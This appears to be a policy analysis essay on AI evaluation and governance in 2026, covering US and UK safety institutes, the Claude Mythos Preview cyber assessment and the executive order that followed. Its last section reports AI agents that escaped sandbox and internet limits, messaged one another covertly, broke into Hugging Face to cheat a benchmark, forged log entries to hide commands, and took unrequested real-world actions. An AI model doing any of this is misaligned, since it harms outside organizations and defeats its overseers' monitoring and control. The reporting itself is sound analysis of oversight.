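AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The difference is striking because most of the leading developers are American. A small budget limits how many specialists a centre can hire, and probably makes it more reliant on developers for tools and advice.

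The two are more alike legally. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model, so both, like METR, have to stay on reasonably good terms with the companies. UK AISI's continued publication also seems to depend on the government of the day. In July 2026 it was discussing its newly released guide to evaluation tools with partner institutes in Seoul, while its American counterpart had stopped publishing its assessments. A British minister who disliked a finding might be able to halt publication, much as the White House did.

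### The American centre in 2026

In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. The order to stop publishing came in June, soon after a presidential order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, a leading role in judging AI models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

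By October the centre had its new name, and the White House was planning to take over some of its leadership. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would report to the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited them to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the White House may already have been involved when the reports stopped. On 8 November AP reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The details are uncertain because AP relied on two anonymous former officials and the White House didn't answer its specific questions.

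Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work. An administration that wants American companies to move fast might alter or suppress a finding that a popular model is dangerous, and critics cited by AP worry about deference to the technology industry. A White House official gave The Information a more practical reason: coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

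Both readings could be right. An evaluator in the White House may have more influence on a decision and less freedom to contradict it afterwards. The new arrangement combines close interest with little publicity, which Boswell treats as signs of instrumental use, but an attempt to suppress inconvenient results would look the same. Without public reports, the centre's evaluators would have to rely on their superiors to pass on bad news, as Woodruff had to at Livermore.

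If the White House values the centre's work, the centre's budget should grow well beyond $10 million. It would be stronger evidence if the centre's findings delayed a release that the administration had wanted, although outsiders might never learn of the delay.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which may serve its interests even though a stronger centre could examine it more closely. OpenAI might prefer a federal centre that tests by agreement to a regulator that could block a release. The centre also no longer publishes its findings, so they can't embarrass the company. Other developers have less direct reasons to care. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing has left if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators.

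### A standard that outsiders can't check

The June order, Executive Order 14409, set up a separate process for models that are good at hacking. Hickok (2026) describes the process in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency build a classified benchmark and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides whether each model has reached that threshold. The government asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days of access before any "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model, but developers can decline to take part.

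There is a reasonable security case for not publishing the benchmark. Attackers who studied it might work out which methods of attack the government can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models on it, a worry that private evaluators such as SecureBio share.

The main objection is that the same agency helps to set the standard and then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch its mistakes. These could be innocent mistakes, like Anthropic's miscounted survey answer, which METR caught only because it could examine the company's evidence. If the NSA made a similar mistake, only the NSA itself or one of the other agencies could catch it. Hickok adds that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO,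 which reviewed the claims about the X-ray laser.

The NSA might also have a stake in the result. If it classes a model as covered, the government can ask for early access to a system that is unusually good at breaking into computers, which an intelligence agency could find useful. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, whose secretary boasted on social media of having thrown Anthropic out of the building for good. Neither fact shows that the NSA would misjudge a model, but both would count as conflicts of interest for a private evaluator.

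Security is a strong reason to keep the test itself secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the rules around it secret. The government could withhold the questions and still publish who makes each decision, what kinds of ability count, how it handles disagreement, and how many models have reached the threshold. SecureBio similarly publishes its methods and overall scores while withholding dangerous details.

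Those rules are part of a wider framework for reviewing powerful models before release, which the administration completed by its deadline of 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller firms and developers of open-source models. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for it to be published. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, who can prepare for the review while their competitors have to guess. Having to guess is a particular problem for open-source developers, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Sharing the framework with some companies also makes it harder to argue that the whole document is too dangerous to reveal, although those companies may have promised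 to keep it confidential.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out. The pages did confirm that Kratsios was involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy said it would continue the case.

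NIST, the centre's parent institute, took the opposite approach in another programme that summer. Developers can submit models for testing on shared tasks, and ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) notes that the results will be public. The programme protects its questions by keeping the test data out of the models' training sets. The stakes are lower than for a test of hacking ability, but the programme shows that the same department can choose to publish evaluations.

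Like the NSA, the AI Evaluator Forum's members apply a standard they helped to write. But they published theirs, so Bak-Coleman could compare it clause by clause with what evaluators had disclosed. Nobody outside the government and a few companies can do the same for the American framework.

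## How did the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview change policy?

The secret American test of AI models' hacking ability dates from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The order is probably the clearest case so far of a developer's evaluation getting a national leader's attention, though people disagree about how much the evaluation changed policy.

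### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious security flaws that attackers could use. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally until it had better safeguards. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before attackers got hold of a similar model.

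The technical evidence came from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working methods of using those flaws, twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named the ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

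The researchers had Mythos Preview search for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, to rule out flaws the model had already read about. It found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure only makes sense with hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. They also reported failures. For example, the model found a flaw in software that separates customers' programs in the cloud, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

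Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use to the project and set a price for partners to pay once that ran out, so it still planned to sell the model.

### What outsiders couldn't check

More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired in April, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of these because publishing them would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify". For some of the secret findings, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic eventually publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This stops Anthropic from inventing a discovery afterwards, but until the document is published, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised to reveal each finding within 135 days of reporting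 it to the software's makers. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August, eleven weeks after Trump signed the order.

The claim of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89 percent of them. But Anthropic, which had hired the contractors, sent them the highest-rated flaws first, so the 198 were probably not a typical sample.

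The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer pointed out in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the 244-page system card, the most formal of the documents, contained no count of zero-days, no list of them and no rate of false alarms. The count appeared only in the announcement and the accompanying blog post. An official could not have learned from the system card how Anthropic had arrived at it.

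### The meeting with the banks

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those invited. Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

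Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, later confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). By the end of the week, the Bank of Canada had also met with Canada's major banks about Mythos, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting.

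US officials may have known more than the public because Anthropic had discussed the model with them before the announcement. But the information still came largely from Anthropic. None of its published examples concerned a bank's own systems, though one browser exploit could have let a hacker's website read data from a victim's bank. Acting on this evidence was reasonable because a mistake would have done little harm. If Anthropic had exaggerated, a few executives would have lost an afternoon and some banks would have improved their security earlier than necessary. A licensing law would need much better evidence, since a mistake would do far more harm.

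The officials also had little reason to do Anthropic a favour. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over the label in court that week. This makes it more likely that the officials found the warning credible, but doesn't show that they were right.

### The British test

UK AISI soon published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its main test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It didn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

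UK AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

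Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If two models each had a 45 percent chance of finishing an attempt, they would still differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is therefore important evidence that it was really better.

The results confirmed that Mythos Preview could plan and carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network once it had access. They didn't show what it could do against a well-defended one, because nobody was defending the simulated networks and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit on computing.

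UK AISI tested the model's ability to attack a simulated network. That test doesn't show how many unknown flaws the model can find in software such as Firefox or OpenBSD. An official would therefore have been wrong to cite the British results as confirmation of Anthropic's widely reported claim of "thousands" of flaws, even though both seemed to show that the model was dangerous.

### The sceptics' case

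Some critics suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained of "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it disclosed a confidential filing on the same day Trump signed the order, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) noted. But Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and on 7 April Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also finalising a comparable model for a small set of companies.

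The most widely cited technical objection came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small, cheap models that anyone can download recovered much of the same analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort concluded that the system of tools and expertise around a model matters more than the model.

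The essay *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* persuasively replies that Fort's models had been told which code to look at and given hints about the problem, whereas Mythos Preview had to search through whole projects. Explaining a flaw is much easier when somebody has already picked out the passage that contains it. Fort answered in a comment on the essay that his test was only a toy experiment, separate from AISLE's real work. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he reports that his company found three more flaws in the operating system FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

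Those three flaws show that Mythos Preview missed some things and had capable competitors. They don't show which system is better, because a large operating system may contain many flaws and the two companies didn't start from the same point. Fort's argument is also less reassuring than some people found it. If ordinary models can do this work with the right tools, Mythos Preview is less special, but dangerous abilities are already more widespread, and withholding one model protects people less.

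In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport considered Mythos Preview's score of 83.1 percent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, solid progress but no "nightmarish leap". Those scores mean that the failure rate fell by about half. The size of the leap also depends heavily on the measure, since Opus 4.6 produced 2 Firefox exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Newport was right that the benchmark alone didn't justify the alarm, but Anthropic had better evidence.

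In flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, Ottenheimer questioned whether Anthropic had found its showcase FreeBSD flaw with Mythos Preview, since the public credit mentioned only "Claude" and an older model had been doing similar work. He later added that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had confirmed by email that he used Mythos Preview. That largely answers the objection, though the answer depends on the word of an Anthropic employee.

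### How the claims held up

Anthropic published its first large set of checks of Mythos Preview's findings on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4 percent as high or critical.

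The 62.4 percent figure is much lower than Anthropic's April sample suggested. If reviewers had kept agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time, they would have confirmed at least 89 percent of these findings as high or critical. Evidently, either the model overrated severity or the first 198 reports were unusually clear cases. The headline claim still holds if the unexamined findings are similar to the rest, because 62.4 percent of 6,202 is nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

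The outside firms were working with Anthropic, so their checks weren't fully independent. The software's own makers provide better evidence, since they have to fix the flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

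The security expert Bruce Schneier still complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Software makers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that the usual 90-day repair period had only just begun, and that many volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down. This explanation is plausible, and a flaw can be real even if its repair is slow. But Schneier was right that readers couldn't examine most of the evidence.

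The most useful independent analysis is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploiting, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of it. The two models had looked equal in some earlier comparisons, partly because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

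Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million of free computing to look for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same software and budget.

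The sceptics were partly right about novelty, but any who thought the danger was invented were wrong. Epoch AI's analysis, the best public evidence, came out on 11 June, nine days after the order, so the officials who drafted the order had to work without it.

### From a licensing idea to a voluntary order

The fullest account of how the order was made is *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. After the Mythos announcement, Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration also seemed to be considering requiring companies to share models with the government before release. Technology companies and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas.

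By the time a draft of the order leaked, sharing had become voluntary, but the draft still gave the government access for 90 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May at a ceremony with the heads of leading technology companies, but he called it off at the last minute. CSIS attributes this to concerns held by the president and his senior advisers, and to opposition from unnamed technology executives. The version he signed on 2 June was largely the same but cut the access period to 30 days. CSIS thinks the change was probably a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials who feared that regulation would slow American companies in their race with China.

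Anthropic had Mythos available internally from 24 February, and many partners were using it several weeks before the April announcement. A 30-day review starting then would have made partners wait until 26 March. A 90-day review would have kept the model from them until 25 May, even though they were the people who were supposed to repair the software. There is therefore a security argument for the shorter period as well as a commercial one. Thirty days is also long enough for much more than a superficial test, since outside evaluators often need 20 working days, or about four weeks.

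Besides the classified threshold and voluntary 30-day access, the provisions on AI models in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) let developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners. They also state that nothing in them authorises a requirement to get permission before developing or releasing a model. This goes further than omitting licensing, because it prevents an agency from later using the order as a basis for compulsory approval. Congress could still require approval by law.

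The rest of the order is mostly about defence, and much of it responds to the problem Anthropic had described. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate how flaws are found and fixes distributed. Agencies must also strengthen federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government was also supposed to hire more security specialists through its Tech Force programme. Hiring may be slow, since Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the programme had brought in only ten people.

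### Did the assessment change the administration's course?

The bank meeting comes closest to passing the four-part test of influence. Officials knew about the assessment, named the model when they explained the meeting, and changed their plans at short notice. Other models were improving too, but that doesn't explain why the meeting took place on that day.

The assessment's influence on the order is harder to establish. Officials clearly had Anthropic's assessment before they wrote the order, but the text doesn't mention Anthropic, Mythos or any test result. The order's design is stronger evidence, because it resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In both, a dangerous model goes first to trusted partners who protect critical infrastructure, though under the order the government helps choose them. CSIS also traces the order to Mythos and mentions no draft from before April.

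If Anthropic had published nothing, a similar model from OpenAI might have prompted much the same order some weeks or months later. OpenAI was already preparing that model when Anthropic made its announcement, and UK AISI had seen hacking ability rise quickly across several companies' models. The assessment therefore probably had more effect on when the government acted than on whether it acted at all.

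CSIS argues that concern about Mythos did very little to change the administration's approach of removing obstacles to AI, and that people who favour speed still had more influence. The retreat from licensing to voluntary sharing, and then from 90 days to 30, supports this view. The order also adds less because five major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models.

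The timing weakens that last point. The centre announced three of the five agreements in May, a month after the Mythos announcement, so the "existing practice" may itself have been partly a response to Mythos, though the dates alone don't prove it. CSIS also gives little weight to the new role for the National Security Agency. That role is a real change, even if developers can decline to take part, because an administration that had been cutting back oversight of AI gave an intelligence agency the job of deciding which commercial models are dangerous.

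CSIS is more convincing about compulsion. Anthropic's assessment seems to have persuaded Hassett, at least for a while, that the government might need to approve models before release, but it didn't persuade the president. The sceptics probably had little to do with that, because the objections CSIS describes were about innovation and competition with China. Someone could accept everything Anthropic had reported about Mythos Preview and still oppose licensing for those reasons.

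## What followed when developers reported break-ins by their own systems?

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview warned that AI models could break into computer systems if asked to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being asked. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported several such incidents over the following months. A developer that reports such an incident comes closer to speaking against its own interest than one that publishes a frightening test score.

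### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, while taking the hacking test ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and left each other messages on an internal service. On 11 and 12 July they used previously unknown software flaws and login details that people had exposed online to get into Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data and more login details.

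The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got it. The attack therefore did not raise their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

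OpenAI's account and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
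| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown party's AI agent attacked it, and that it has told law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

### Two reports on one attack

The outside investigators were two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

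| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | May to 19 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | Its own systems, records and staff | Records that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine of its researchers |
| Missed warnings and weak safeguards | Included | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

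The two accounts agree on the main events but emphasize different motives. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so they could fool it, a motive OpenAI also describes. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would stop agents from stealing them but not from interfering with whatever is judging them.

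The widely quoted figures also come from the outside report. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had planted false entries to test whether they could disguise their own commands. The false entries METR found were small and easy to spot, but it acknowledged that successful tampering might leave no trace, which is a problem for evaluators who rely on such transcripts.

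METR depended on OpenAI for its data but found a good way to check whether the data were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of the break-in, and added about 1,000 more after METR pointed out gaps. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

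The analysis was weaker. The three people doing it couldn't read such long transcripts, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5 percent of the agents' activity to that model and most of the rest to an unreleased research model. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol summarised an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled METR.

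METR also got a narrower investigation than it wanted. The Decoder reports that METR had just called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to study how the "motives" behind the worst ones arose in training. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the role of training or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair because the tasks were impossible, but it also suited OpenAI, which hadn't designed the test.

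METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the text notes. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few evaluators have described so plainly how their need for future access can affect a report.

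Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's most damaging admission, that a team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, before the attack. OpenAI also conceded that the leaders who handled the July outage hadn't grasped the significance of these signs. Outsiders didn't check either claim, but both are easy to believe because anyone suing OpenAI could use them against the company.

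In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so this is weak evidence that the system would catch a different incident.

### How voluntary were the disclosures?

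OpenAI quickly accepted responsibility, a day after it connected its agents to the attack, but it had less choice than that speed suggests. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, gone to law enforcement, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If OpenAI had stayed silent and investigators had traced the agents, it would have had to explain both the attack and the silence. The admission about late May was more voluntary, since outsiders could not easily have discovered what happened then.

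The law required little in response. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged the attack below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires developers to report such incidents.

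Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported that three Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI's admission may have made Anthropic's easier, because the second company to report a break-in attracts less blame than the first, but the timing alone can't establish that.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them in detail. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself told the government. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and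 in early October told the police, who criticised the delay of about two months.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. A rule that required companies to report within, say, three days of discovering an incident would barely have helped the police, and could even discourage companies from looking hard for incidents. The visa disclosure is probably the most voluntary of the major ones, since the applications had attracted no public attention. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors would have reacted badly to learning of a concealed incident.

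### Pauses and promises

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It took these steps partly because of the July attack and partly to prepare for the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

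In September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites that summer. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

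The shelved release is unusually good evidence of instrumental use, because a test result apparently changed an existing plan. The test also measured propensity, which developers have tended to neglect. But the decision seems to have followed more from that test than from anything OpenAI had disclosed about July.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Both companies have since named evaluators, and Anthropic's include Accenture, despite its business ties to the company. Neither company committed to a slower pace at the time.

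Amodei followed up on 30 November with an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wanted independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Some safety experts thought the outline would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

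### Inquiries and the White House Accord

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The testimony and documents could reveal much more than a voluntary report, but the public might not see them.

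On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
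- A team inside the company that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. It also appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and largely how (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, who reported far too little pollution. In *Schellman CEO*, which describes the Accord as having a "giant loophole", Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap is clear from the Accord itself.

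### What has happened under the Accord since

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting them.

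The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on such incidents. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises the limits its operator has set by taking significant actions nobody instructed. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence and find root causes before restarting a system. If companies had followed the guidance in May, OpenAI's team would probably have had a reportable incident weeks before the attack.

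On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The dates let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they don't make the auditor more independent.

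Legal risk may explain why companies hesitate to report. As Hoefer notes, a candid account of what engineers knew helps prevent the next incident, but it also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a short item on a software vendor's site, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If agencies do so, companies would probably report more, but each report would be a little less convincing as a statement against interest because the company would risk less by making it.

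### Did the admissions change decisions?

The four-part test gives different answers for different decisions:

| Decision | Did the decision makers have the disclosure in time? | Did they cite it? | Did it change the plan? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes, it knew the facts directly | Yes | Yes, it delayed planned training | Astra's hacking abilities |
| FTC investigation | Apparently not | Unclear | Unclear | Earlier concerns about the companies |
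| White House Accord | Yes | Unclear | Only slightly | Amodei's essay, company lobbying |
| Task force's demand for incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, the Accord had no such demand | Earlier incidents |

Axios reported in September that the FTC investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If that is correct, the disclosure can't have started the investigation, though it may have widened it. Baker Botts, however, presents the investigation as part of a response to the summer's break-ins.

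The Accord's first layer, which is meant to stop models from entering systems in unintended ways, appears to be a response to the break-ins. But the administration had repeatedly preferred what Trump called "self-policing" to legislation, and the Accord continued that policy. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Meta's chief executive began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner the week before. The break-ins may therefore have created the demand for a response, while the companies had a large say in what it was.

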